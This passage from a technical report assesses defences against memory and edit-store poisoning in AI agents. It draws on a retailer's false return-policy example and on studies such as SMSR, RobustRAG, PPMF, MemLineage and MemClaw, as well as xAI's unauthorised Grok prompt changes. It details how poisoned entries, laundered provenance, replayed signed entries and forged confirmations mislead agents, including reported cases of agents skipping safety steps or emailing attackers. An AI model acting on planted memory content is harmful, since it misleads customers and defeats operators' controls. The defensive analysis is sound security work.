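| 5 | 20 | 13 |
| 10 | 38 | 27 |

Retrieving more entries helped the attacker here because it included poisoned entries that had previously ranked too low to be retrieved. An operator could reduce this risk by retrieving fewer entries, but a poisoned entry that ranks first would then compete with fewer other entries.

These results may depend on how the agent searched its memory. It ranked entries by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The question and the genuine entries contained the victim's patient number, but the poisoned entries also contained a second number, which made them a worse match. An embedding search might have ranked the entries differently. Dong and colleagues also found that harmless entries weakened MINJA when it swapped patient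 numbers, but had much less effect when it swapped drug names.

How hard a store is to poison depends less on its total number of entries than on how many genuine entries closely match the question. The retailer could have 10,000 corrections and only one about the return window. The experiment therefore doesn't support the study's suggestion that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison.

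### Why a false policy looks like a true one

An attacker can copy the genuine correction and change only the number. If the retailer had decided on 90 days instead of 14, the genuine correction would have the same text as the attacker's entry.

A filter that reads only the text therefore has nothing to judge by except the number, and 90 days is a plausible one. (For a theorem on the limits of content filters, see "What do provenance checks establish, and what do they miss?")

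Checking the entry against a trusted source adds the missing information. For its own attack, the January 2026 study suggests checking any claim that a patient's records have moved against a database that nobody can alter. The retailer could compare new entries with its published returns policy. If an entry gave a 90-day limit and the published limit was 14 days, the software could hold the entry until a manager had reviewed it.

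Checking an entry against its source works only if the attacker can't change the source as well. If staff took the 90-day figure from a supplier's PDF, checking the entry against that PDF would confirm the mistake. The source also has to be current. On the day the retailer shortens its return window, its website may still list 30 days, and the check would block the genuine 14-day correction. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask someone, not to delete the entry automatically.

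Many entries have no such source. Staff might record an unpublished custom, such as the shop accepting opened boxes at Christmas. A biased entry, such as one that makes the assistant negative about a brand of kettle, doesn't state a fact that could be checked against a database.

If the assistant can check a stored correction against a reliable policy page, it could answer from that page instead. The store is most useful for facts that aren't written down anywhere else, and the retailer can't check those entries this way.

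## What do provenance checks establish, and what do they miss?

When staff can't check what an entry claims, they may still be able to check where it came from. A provenance tag is attached to an entry, records its origin and can be checked for tampering. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a defence called Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval. It rejects entries without a valid tag, then answers each question several times from random samples of the remaining entries, so that a few false ones rarely decide the result. The study is a single-author preprint that tested the defence on 15 questions about one invented company's policies.

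### How a keyed tag works

A keyed tag is a short code that software computes from a message and a secret key. SMSR uses a standard method, HMAC-SHA256:

tag = HMAC_K(content ‖ session ‖ time)

K is the key, and ‖ joins the entry's text, the session's identifier and the time of writing into one message. At the retailer, the process would work like this:

1. A manager submits "The return window is now 14 days, not 30" through the approved tool.
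2. A signing service, which holds the key, computes the tag and stores it with the entry.
3. When a customer asks a question, the software recomputes the tag for each entry and ignores any entry whose tag doesn't match.
4. The search ranks the entries that remain.

An attacker who breaks into the database can add a 90-day entry but can't compute a tag for it. Sharma shows that, under standard assumptions about HMAC, a forged tag has at most a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of passing.

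In Sharma's tests, unsigned false entries succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases without a defence and in none with the tag check. They succeeded almost as often against a set of content filters (see "Can a poisoned edit be recognised from its text or from the model's answers?"). Each figure comes from only 15 questions, but the zero result doesn't depend on the sample size, because the software removes unsigned entries before the model receives them. The result confirms that the check works as designed.

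The check can't restore a correction that someone has damaged. If the attacker changes 14 to 90 in the genuine entry, its tag no longer matches and the software ignores the entry. Customers then hear the outdated 30 days, rather than the attacker's 90 or the correct 14. Sharma's attacker can only add entries, so the tests don't cover this case.

### What a valid tag leaves open

A valid tag shows that an entry came through the approved write path and has not been altered since, but not that the entry is true. If a manager mistypes 14 as 41, or an employee deliberately enters a false number, the entry still gets a valid tag.

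The tag also doesn't show where the content came from. If the retailer's assistant reads a supplier's PDF containing the 90-day claim and saves it through the approved path, the signing service will sign it. Sharma tested this kind of attack using only the normal chat interface, so the agent itself wrote and signed the false entries. Those entries reached the pool of retrieved entries in all 150 trials.

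*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) found the same weakness when false records of an agent's own work led the agent to skip a safety step. Keeping only signed entries left the attack's success rate at 99% to 100% on all three models, no better than with no defence. Ignoring the memory and always performing the step reduced the success rate to zero, but made the agent repeat the step when it had already done it.

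False content can also reach a model without passing through its memory. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) notes that signing memory entries doesn't protect against false text that arrives as the output of a tool. If the retailer's assistant can search the web, a tag check on the edit store won't catch a false policy page in the search results.

Even for stored entries, the tag covers only the data used to compute it. SMSR's tag includes the text but apparently not the search vector, so someone who could change that vector might hide a genuine entry without invalidating its tag. A system like GRACE would need to sign each key, value and radius, not just the readable note beside them. The tag also doesn't protect against an altered retriever that ranks a genuine but outdated entry first.

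Old entries are also a problem, because their tags stay valid until the key changes. Suppose staff delete last year's entry allowing 90 days for Christmas purchases. An attacker with a backup could put it back with its original tag, and SMSR would accept it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) adds an append-only log. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves the original record in place, so staff can see that someone deleted it.

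Sharma recommends changing the key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates every earlier entry. This may be acceptable for an agent's notes about past conversations, but it would switch off the 14-day correction while the policy was still in force. The retailer would have to sign its current corrections again, preferably after reviewing them, because automatic re-signing would give any false entries new tags too. (For who should hold the key, see "Who should be able to write, approve and use entries?")

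*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) shows that checks on text also miss influence that persists in cached model states.

### Are tags necessary?

Sharma presents a theorem that no filter can guarantee safety by judging content alone. It covers any fixed rule that reads an entry and a question, then admits or rejects the entry. Sharma assumes that fluent text exists close to any question in the embedding space, and claims that an attacker can then always find a false entry that the rule admits.

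A fixed rule about content can keep out every false entry. A rule that rejects everything does this, but it is useless. A list of approved sentences is also a fixed rule about content, and if the list is accurate, it admits only genuine corrections.

Sharma constructs a false entry on the same topic as the question, shows that it would pass any test of similarity to the question, and concludes that it would pass any filter. This last step of the proof works for similarity thresholds, but not for a filter that compares the number of days in an entry with the retailer's published policy.

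A false correction can read exactly like a genuine one, so telling them apart requires outside information, such as who submitted the entry or what a trusted source says. A provenance tag provides some of that information, but there are other ways to get it.

### Outvoting a false entry

An authorised user can get a false entry signed, so SMSR limits how many of the retrieved entries the model sees at once. It retrieves m entries with valid tags, draws k of them at random, and has the model answer from that sample. It repeats this n times. A second model, the judge, labels each answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither", and the system returns an answer with the most frequent label.

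Suppose t of the m retrieved entries are poisoned. The chance that a sample contains none of them is

p_clean = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Sharma's main setting is m = 20, k = 5 and n = 5. With one poisoned entry, p_clean is 15/20, or 0.75, so each sample has a 25% chance of including it.

The worst case is that every sample with the poisoned entry produces the malicious answer. The chance that a majority of the n answers are malicious is then at most

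bound = Σ C(n, i) × (1 − p_clean)^i × p_clean^(n − i)

where i runs from the smallest majority up to n. For five answers, the chances of exactly three, four and five affected samples are 8.8%, 1.5% and 0.1%, which add up to 10.4%. The table shows how quickly the bound rises with more poisoned entries. The last column gives the number of entries that the system would have to retrieve to keep the bound at or below 10%.

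| Poisoned entries among 20 | Chance that a sample is clean | Bound on a malicious majority | Retrieved entries needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 55% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 40% | 68.4% | 57 |

The bound depends on the number of poisoned entries among those retrieved, not in the whole store. Sharma suggests limiting that number by capping how much each user can write and checking for near-duplicates. A duplicate check could also flag the retailer's genuine change from 14 to 21 days, because the new entry would closely resemble the existing one.

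### A majority or just the most votes?

The calculation covers a malicious majority, but the algorithm returns the most frequent of three labels, even if that label has no majority. With five answers, two could be labelled "malicious", two "correct" and one "neither", and the algorithm doesn't specify how to break the tie. With seven answers, the algorithm could return "malicious" when only three answers have that label and the other two labels have two each.

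If ties went to the attacker, two affected samples out of five could be enough to win. With one poisoned entry among 20, the same worst-case calculation would give 36.7% instead of 10.4%. With seven answers, Sharma's bound is 7.1%, but it rises to 24.4% if three votes can win. These wins also require the clean samples to split between "correct" and "neither", which could easily happen because only some samples will contain the genuine entry.

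In some of Sharma's tests with a smaller store, the attack succeeded slightly more often than the bound allows. When the attacker planted one, two or three paraphrased entries, the success rates were 43.1%, 83.1% and 96.2%, against bounds of 41.5%, 81.2% and 94.5%. Sharma attributes the differences to chance, which could explain all three, but ties that went to the attacker would have the same effect.

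### How would the judge know?

The judge is a more serious obstacle in real use. In the tests, each question came with a known correct answer and a known malicious one, but the algorithm gives the judge only the customer's question and the assistant's answer. The judge can't identify "The return window is 90 days" as the malicious answer without the retailer's policy. If the judge has the policy, the assistant could use it to answer the customer.

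The software could instead group answers by meaning, without trying to label the correct one. Sharma's results suggest this grouping matters. In a single run of the 15 questions, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the system treated only identically worded answers as matching. Two answers giving the same false figure could beat three differently worded versions of "I don't know". When the judge labelled the same answers by meaning, the attack's success rate fell to 13.3%, although later repetitions put it at 37.8%.

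Even with grouping by meaning, random sampling treats a genuine entry the same way as a false one, which is a problem specific to edit stores. Suppose the retailer's assistant retrieves 20 entries, including a genuine one giving 14 days and a false one giving 90, with the rest about other subjects. Each sample has a 25% chance of including the genuine entry, so it appears in a majority of samples only 10.4% of the time. Most samples contain neither the genuine entry nor the false one, and the model will probably answer 30 days from its base weights.

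The retailer could store the correction in several wordings. With four versions among the 20 retrieved entries, at least one would appear in a majority of samples about 86% of the time. But an attacker who can add several entries benefits from repetition in the same way.

### How well the sampling worked

The table shows the attack success rates for false entries with valid tags. In the tests with planted entries, Sharma put the entries directly in the store and tagged them. In the chat test, the agent wrote the entries.

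| Test | No defence | Tag check only | Tag check and sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planted entry, 10 genuine entries in the store | 93.3 | 100 | 37.8 |
| Three planted entries, 10 genuine entries in the store | 93.3 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| One planted entry, 20 genuine entries in the store | not reported | not reported | 8.0 |
| Entry written by the agent after a chat, 20 genuine entries in the store | 65.3 | not reported | 5.3 |

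The tag check alone did not help, as expected. Sampling worked well against a single false entry in the larger store but barely worked against three in the smaller one. Sharma did not test two or three false entries in the larger store, where the bounds are 40% and 68%.

The 8.0% comes from 450 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.8% to 10.9%. The interval extends past the 10.4% bound, although Sharma calls the result safely below it. The trials also repeat the same 15 questions 30 times each, so they are weaker evidence about new questions than 450 different questions would be. A second model also gave 8.0%. Both models are versions of Claude, though Sharma describes the second result as evidence that the defence works across model families.

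A low attack success rate doesn't mean users got the right answer. An assistant that replies "I don't know" has avoided the malicious answer, and Sharma doesn't report how often it gave the correct one during an attack. Without an attack, accuracy on ordinary questions was 90% with the tag check alone and 85% with sampling added. These figures come from 80 trials across four set-ups, so if each set-up had 20 trials, the difference is one question.

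Sampling also takes ten model calls per question instead of one, because the assistant and the judge each run five times. Sharma compared it with a simpler defence modelled on A-MemGuard, which answers once with the memory and once without, and keeps the memory-free answer if the two differ. In the same store, 3.8% of attacks succeeded against this defence, compared with 8.0% against SMSR, although it offers no formal bound. But it would be useless for an edit store, because it would discard every genuine correction that changes the model's answer.

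### Guarantees for retrieved documents

RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), offers a stronger kind of guarantee for retrieval corpora. It divides the retrieved passages into separate groups and has the model answer from each group alone. One version then counts how many of these answers contain each keyword and writes a final answer from the most frequent keywords. Another version combines the groups' predictions for each next token. In both versions, a false passage can directly affect only its own group's answer.

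Suppose the retailer's assistant searches ten documents. Six give a 14-day return window, and one false document gives 90 days. If the model reads each document separately, "14" gets six votes and "90" gets one. The attacker can't gain a second vote by rewriting the false document.

Xiang and colleagues define robustness as a lower limit on the quality of the answer, whatever the attacker writes in a fixed number of passages. They mainly consider one malicious passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, their system, RobustRAG, answered 71% correctly with no attack, and they could prove that it would still answer 38% correctly under any such attack. An ordinary system answered 69% correctly with no attack and had no guarantee. In tests, RobustRAG reduced the success rate of known attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

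The 38% can't be compared directly with SMSR's bound, because the 38% concerns correct answers and the bound concerns only malicious ones. A system that always says "I don't know" would satisfy SMSR's bound perfectly but have no useful guarantee under RobustRAG.

Sharma argues that RobustRAG's guarantee doesn't apply to agent memories because it assumes a fixed corpus and a limit on the number of poisoned passages. The objection about the fixed corpus seems too strong. The guarantee concerns the passages retrieved for one question, regardless of how they got into the store, and it holds even if the attacker knows the whole system and can place the malicious passages anywhere in the ranking. The limit on the number of poisoned passages is a real restriction, but SMSR also requires one.

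The retailer's main difficulty is that useful genuine passages have to outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, as Xiang and colleagues point out, even a person couldn't work out the right answer from the passages alone. A news story may appear in many documents, but the return window may appear in only one entry, and one 14-day entry against one 90-day entry is a tie. Later work makes a similar assumption. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which also combines results from different subsets of the retrieved texts, poisons one of eight texts by default (20%, rounded down).

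### Labels that survive rewriting

A tag on the finished entry can't show that its content came from an outside document, so some newer systems record the source and keep that record when an agent summarises or rewrites the text. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how, without such a record, an agent can summarise a procedure suggested by a web page as something the user normally does, then treat it as the user's own instruction in a later session. The supplier's 90-day claim could similarly be rewritten as "Store policy: returns accepted for 90 days."

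Their system, PPMF, gives each source a level of authority. From lowest to highest, these are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. A claim in a summary can have no more authority than its least trusted source:

authority(claim) ≤ min authority(sources of the claim)

If the retailer's assistant combines a manager's confirmed note with the supplier's PDF, any claim that depends on the PDF is still labeled external. Only a recorded event, such as a user confirming that particular action, can raise the level. The platform stores these labels outside the text, so an attacker can't gain authority by writing "confirmed by the manager" in the PDF.

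In 30 synthetic attack cases with summaries written by Qwen2.5-14B, PPMF cut the rate of unauthorised actions from 93% to zero, and all 12 legitimate actions still worked. As with the keyed tag, the rules guarantee the zero as long as the labels are correct. Naming the source in the summary without enforcing it did not help. With a smaller Qwen model, attacks succeeded 97% of the time when the summaries named their sources and 87% when they didn't.

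Xu and colleagues also tested damaged labels. With 20% of the labels missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81% of legitimate actions went ahead, because the system treats a missing label as untrusted. Forging 10% of the confirmations let 8.8% of attacks succeed, and marking 10% of risky actions as less risky let 11.2% succeed.

*MemLineage* signs each entry and also records which earlier entries influenced it. Ouyang and Hou rate trust from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external) and give each influence a weight w between 0 and 1. A new entry takes the worst rating of any parent whose influence exceeds a threshold τ:

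trust(new entry) = max { trust(parent) : w(parent, new entry) > τ }

The *MemLineage* paper compares its defence with signatures alone on three scripted attacks. Signatures stopped an entry from an unregistered writer, but not a false entry saved through an approved route or one that the agent derived from outside content. *MemLineage* stopped all three. The scripts fixed the attacker's text and the system's decisions in advance, so these tests check the mechanism but don't measure success rates. In a small test with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with *MemLineage*.

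The label can still disappear if the system underestimates an influence. In one of Ouyang and Hou's examples, the estimated weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite, so the weights over five steps are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With the threshold τ at 0.3, the external label survives four steps but not the fifth. The default rule then treats the entry as trusted because it has no parent above the threshold.

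A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions that rely on an entry with no recorded parent. But a correction that a manager types directly also has no parent, so this setting would block sensitive actions based on it until someone confirmed them. Giving every entry in the prompt full weight avoids losing the label, but it can mark a genuine correction as external just because the PDF was in the prompt when the assistant drafted the correction.

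An entry can lose its source through an agent's own summary, a trusted tool that repeats outside text, or false corroboration. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a proof by Louck that no defence based on an entry's content or history is sound against this kind of laundering. Louck concludes that the system must attach the origin when it first writes the entry.

Ordinary software faults can remove labels too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes *altk-evolve*, an agent memory system that rebuilt each record from a fixed list of fields when it merged similar entries. The merge silently dropped any source information not on the list, including a tag that another team relied on. The developers fixed this by requiring the merge to preserve such information and adding an automatic test for it.

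### What source labels can do about a false fact

Even with perfect labels, both PPMF and *MemLineage* would let the retailer's assistant give a customer the false 90-day answer, because they restrict actions such as sending money or deleting files. PPMF allows external entries to support reading and retrieval, and Ouyang and Hou count an agent as behaving correctly when it answers an ordinary question from an external document. To block the false answer, the retailer would have to treat stating a policy as a restricted action that needs a confirmed source.

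A correct label also doesn't show whether the labelled text is true. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that its memory system keeps the original sources recoverable through updates, and notes that this holds whether or not the generated summaries are true. A summary that changes 14 days to 40 could still link to the right policy page, and staff could find the mistake by checking that page.

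Source records are especially useful after someone discovers a false entry. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording the question that triggered each retrieval, the entries retrieved, their original sources and whatever the entries influenced. If the retailer's staff learned that the supplier's PDF was false, they could use this record to find the 90-day entry, the gift-receipt entry that copied it and the answers that relied on either.

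Software can also reconstruct these links from an agent's activity. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tracks content from its source through memory and later sessions. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios created for the study, NeuroTaint identified these flows with an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.52 for FIDES, an earlier system that tracks trust labels while an agent runs. NeuroTaint audits an agent's activity after the agent has acted, so it could help the retailer find customers who received the wrong answer, but it wouldn't have stopped the assistant from giving it.

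## Who should be able to write, approve and use entries?

Source labels help only if someone has decided which sources the assistant should trust. The retailer must decide who can add a correction, who has to approve it, and what the assistant may do with an unconfirmed entry. The table lists seven controls that could apply between someone writing an entry and the assistant answering a customer.

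| Control | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate store for each customer or company | One user's false entry reaching another user | Users can't benefit from each other's entries |
| Write access for only a few accounts | Changes from every other account | Slower corrections and more work for a few people |
| A staging area and a second approver | A false entry from one person or one stolen password | Delay, and tired approvers may stop reading closely |
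| A signing key kept outside the application | Forged entries from someone who controls the database | Another service to run and protect |
| An append-only log | Secret changes and deletions | Someone has to read it, and private details stay in it |
| Expiry dates | False entries that last for years unnoticed | True corrections lapse unless someone renews them |
| Removal of everything from a compromised source | Other false entries from the same source | Genuine entries from that source go too |

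Researchers have tested some ways of separating users and scoring writers. The argument for second approvers, separate keys, expiry dates and removal by source is based on how the attacks work rather than on measured results.

### Separate stores

Giving each customer a separate memory stops one customer from using MINJA to mislead another. It doesn't stop a hostile web page from planting claims in the memory of a customer who asks the assistant to summarise the page, because that attack needs only that customer's memory.

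Separate stores also don't stop the customer with the two-month-old kettle from telling the assistant that the return window is 90 days, letting it save the remark, and asking about returns the next day. Only that customer would get the false answer, but that customer is also the one who wants it. The assistant should therefore take policies only from the staff's edit store, and use a customer's memory for details such as shoe size.

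The software can enforce this separation before the model receives any text. *AIM* (2026) describes a memory system that applies a fixed rule in the search index, so a search can't return another user's private entries. But complete separation also prevents agents from sharing useful knowledge (*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, 2026).

A running system may not enforce the access rules in its design. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, their own commercial memory service. They divided 24 agents into four groups. One agent in each group stored two secrets, one for the whole group and one for itself, and every agent then searched for every secret. The service returned the secret in 72 of the 164 searches (44%) where the agent had no right to it. A separate test with different entries found no leaks in 80 searches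 by agents from other groups.

Margalit and colleagues also found that an agent could fetch another group's entry directly if it had the entry's identifier. The software checked only that the agent and the entry belonged to the same company. The operator fixed this the next day, and the service then blocked all 36 attempts in a repeat test.

These tests measured who could read an entry and did not test poisoning. But a search that returns another group's secrets can also return that group's false entries, so a fault like this could defeat the protection separate stores are meant to give.

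### Sharing by permission

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, combine a private memory for each user with a shared one. Each entry m carries a permanent record of the agents that helped create it and the resources, such as databases, that they used. When agent a serves user u, it can use the entry only if

agents(m) ⊆ agents u may use, and resources(m) ⊆ resources a may use

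In a test with five users asking about news articles, sharing memory reduced calls to the underlying databases by up to 61% compared with separate memories, while average accuracy stayed above 90%. This gives some idea of how many extra calls complete separation requires when users ask similar questions.

Rezazadeh and colleagues' rule protects secrets rather than accuracy, and they did not test a poisoning attack. Everyone may receive an entry that came from tools everyone may use, so a customer's false remark could spread further than a manager's confidential note. In one of their simulated companies, only the strategy director could use all four agents, so the director would also be exposed to false entries from every other role.

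A store of corrections also needs to restrict who can write each entry, and the restriction should be tighter for entries that can reach more people.

### Writing and approving

*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that access rights don't settle which proposed memories should become shared and lasting. The retailer could keep proposed corrections in a staging area that the customer-service assistant can't read until a second person has approved or rejected each one.

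*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a similar separation, in which a colleague's edits to a shared workspace stay in a draft and don't affect the published version. The system has three roles: owners, stewards who can edit, and viewers who can't change the original. But owners have full control, so an attacker could gain it with just one owner's password. The rights below divide owners' power further.

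| Role at the retailer | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Ask questions and add to their own memory | Write to the edit store |
| Customer-service assistant | Read approved corrections and the current customer's memory | Write to the edit store or take policies from a customer's memory |
| Drafting assistant | Read supplier documents and propose corrections | Approve or sign anything |
| Editor | Write and revise proposals | Approve their own proposals, including those an assistant drafted for them |
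| Policy manager | Approve or reject other people's proposals | Change the text while approving it |
| Signing service | Sign the exact text that the manager approved | Write or change text |
| Administrator | Maintain the database and the prompt software | Use the signing key or release a prompt change alone |

The signing service has to check the approval itself. If it signs whatever the application sends, an attacker who controls the application can get false entries signed without obtaining the key.

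Replacing an entry should need the same approval as adding one. When MemClaw accepted two contradictory entries, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases that Margalit and colleagues tested, usually within about six seconds. This is convenient for honest updates, but it would also let an attacker's new 90-day entry replace the genuine 14-day one.

MemClaw's duplicate check caused the opposite problem by rejecting 206 of 400 writes before the service could look for contradictions. Repetitive test data explains some of these rejections, but such a check could also reject a genuine change from 14 to 21 days. A manager who can see both entries side by side can better decide which should apply.

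### The four attackers

An employee with an editor's account can propose the 90-day entry but can't approve it. An administrator can put it straight into the database, but it would lack a valid tag. The administrator could still delete the 14-day entry, so the log has to be somewhere the administrator can't change it, and staff should get an alert when an approved entry disappears. An editor and a manager who work together can defeat all these controls, as can anyone who takes over the signing service.

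Ordinary customers cannot write to the edit store. If the retailer collects corrections from customers who mark answers as wrong, those reports should go to the staging area too. An attacker could send hundreds of them, so reviewers shouldn't treat the number of reports as evidence for a correction.

The outsider is more likely to succeed. Once the drafting assistant reads a supplier's false PDF and proposes a 90-day return window, every later step looks legitimate. A second approver helps only if they check a source other than the PDF, for example by asking the person who sets the returns policy.

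None of these rights restrict an operator or intermediary who controls the final prompt, so changes to the prompt and to the software that builds it need separate review.

### The change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes a statement in which xAI blamed a change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company admitted that whoever made the change had bypassed its review process.

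xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to problems that automated systems missed. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February.

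On that earlier occasion, in February, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved prompt change. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), reviewers missed the change before a larger update went live. Someone then bypassed review in May, so it had failed in two different ways within about three months.

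The new measures did not prevent another failure in July, when Grok posted replies containing Nazi references. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI traced the problem to a July 7 update to code that fed into the bot. The company removed the old code and promised to publish the new system prompt.

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, found that xAI's published prompts had never included one of the instructions the company blamed, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. He called xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

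xAI did publish some changes. In another post, Willison links to one that told Grok 4 to base its responses on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. xAI lists a public collection of prompts for both its chat assistant and its bot on X.

The May incident involved an instruction in a system prompt, not a false fact in an edit store, and xAI described the July failure as a faulty update rather than an attack. Both still show why the retailer shouldn't limit its checks to one prompt file. Its software could block any prompt that differs from the approved version, and log the complete prompt after every other component has added its text. Neither step would stop an outside gateway from altering requests after they leave the retailer's systems.

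The May change was also easy to notice because it affected replies on unrelated subjects. An insider who changed only the return window would give users much less reason to complain.

### Trust scores for writers

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, lists memory and context poisoning (ASI06) among its top ten threats to AI agents. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a defence that keeps an agent's memory on the user's own computer and records which agent wrote each entry. The software gives each agent a trust score and stops those below 0.3 from writing or deleting entries.

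Bhardwaj tested the scores on groups of ten simulated agents that each performed 200 operations. When one agent wrote false entries from the start, its score ended at 0.05, while the honest agents averaged 0.95. In another test, an agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then began contradicting existing entries. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.25, so the software would eventually have blocked it.

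The tests measured trust scores, not how many false entries got in first or whether they changed any answers. The paper gives this formula for updating a score:

new trust = old trust + δ / (1 + 0.01n)

Here δ is the size of the latest signal and n is the number of earlier signals about the agent. A contradictory entry has a δ of −0.02. An agent that starts with full trust could therefore write more than 40 contradictory entries before its score fell below 0.3. The simulations used a different formula and a starting score of 0.67, so it may have taken fewer entries there.

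Trust scores suit a memory that receives hundreds of entries from many agents better than a small store in which every sentence matters. The retailer's attacker needs only one false entry. An honest manager who changes the window from 14 to 21 days also contradicts an existing entry, and would lose trust as a result.

### Limits on what an entry can do

A system can also limit how much influence an entry has after it enters the store. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that the same text can be legitimate or harmful depending on who supplied it and what the user asked for. They set out the information an ideal check would need, such as which input caused an action and where that input came from, but they don't claim that software can yet obtain this information perfectly.

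In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how poisoned entries affect a safety guard, a model that decides whether to let a user's request through. The guard's memory describes known attack techniques. Each entry gives conditions for refusing a request and for allowing a similar but harmless one. The guard, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reads the most relevant entries before it decides.

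Choi and colleagues planted memory entries designed to make the guard either allow harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. They tested one attacker who could influence the memory only through its normal learning process and another who could write to it directly. Each column of the table gives the results, in percent, for the attack aimed at that column's outcome.

| Attacker's access | Planted entries | Harmful requests allowed | Harmless requests refused |
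|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.1 | 10.8 |
| Normal learning process | 10 | 2.1 | 10.8 |
| Normal learning process | 20 | 2.5 | 15.4 |
| Direct writing | 10 | 1.2 | 22.1 |
| Direct writing | 20 | 2.1 | 32.1 |
| Direct writing, planted entries at one-tenth weight | 10 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| Direct writing, planted entries at one-tenth weight | 20 | 2.1 | 10.8 |

The attacks hardly changed how many harmful requests got through, but direct writing tripled refusals of harmless requests. So the abstract's claim that the guard stays stable under poisoning holds for only one of the two attacks.

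Choi and colleagues attribute the low rate of harmful requests getting through to the guard receiving entries as context that doesn't bind its decision. Their test can't confirm this, because other parts of the system also protected the guard. Planted entries meant to allow harmful requests made up at most 6.7% of the search results, and a separate filter removed about 40% of those.

Labelling an entry as context may offer little protection by itself. In-context edits are also just text in the prompt, and the models in earlier tests usually followed them. The guard probably resisted better because it had learned in training what harmful requests look like, whereas the retailer's model has no comparable knowledge of the current return window.

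An edit store can't copy this design unchanged, because the 14-day entry doesn't correct anything if the model can treat it as a suggestion and keep its old answer.

The retailer could instead make an entry's influence depend on approval, as in the last two rows of the table. *MEMBRANE* converts cosine similarity to a scale from 0 to 1, then ranks entries by similarity multiplied by weight. The false 90-day entry has a cosine of 0.85, which converts to 0.925, but one-tenth weight lowers its score to about 0.09. An approved entry about delivery has a cosine of only 0.41 but scores 0.705, so it ranks above the false entry.

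At that weight, an unapproved entry would almost never reach the prompt, and in the tests none did. But if the search returns five entries and the store holds only three approved ones, the false entry could still take one of the two remaining places. Leaving unapproved entries out of the search altogether is simpler and safer, but then a manager's urgent correction has no effect until someone approves it.

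An unapproved entry that conflicts with the approved policy could still serve as a warning. The assistant could give the approved answer and alert staff, or pass the question to a person. But if it passed on every disputed question, one planted entry could send all questions about returns to a queue. For refunds, the order system should apply the 14-day limit itself, so that a false answer from the assistant can't authorise a payment.

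### Expiry and removal

An entry's expiry date should depend on how long the policy will apply, not on how old the entry is. The retailer could give a Christmas exception a fixed end date and set a date to review the 14-day rule. Staff need a reminder before that date, and if nobody renews the entry, the assistant should refer questions about returns to a person rather than go back to 30 days.

When staff discover a compromised source, they need to find everything that depends on it. The permission rule in *Collaborative Memory* offers one way to do this. If the company withdraws the agents' access to the supplier's documents, the agents can no longer use any entry that lists those documents as a source. When Rezazadeh and colleagues granted and withdrew access to collections of scientific texts, agents used only the collections they had permission to use. The tests did not include a compromised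 source, and the rule would miss a copied entry that had not kept the original's list of sources.

Records of how one entry led to another can help find copies. In Margalit and colleagues' tests, MemClaw correctly traced all 50 chains of four linked entries back to their start and identified the right writer at each step. But the test software had recorded every link, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would fail to record one.

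Removing entries can also conflict with other goals. *GateMem* (2026) tested shared memories on 91 long conversations involving several people and found a consistent tension between being useful, respecting access rights and forgetting deleted information.

If an attacker steals an editor's password and gets false corrections approved, staff should suspend every entry proposed from that account since the theft, including genuine ones, and review each before restoring it. If the 14-day correction is among them, the assistant should send questions about returns to a person until the review is complete.
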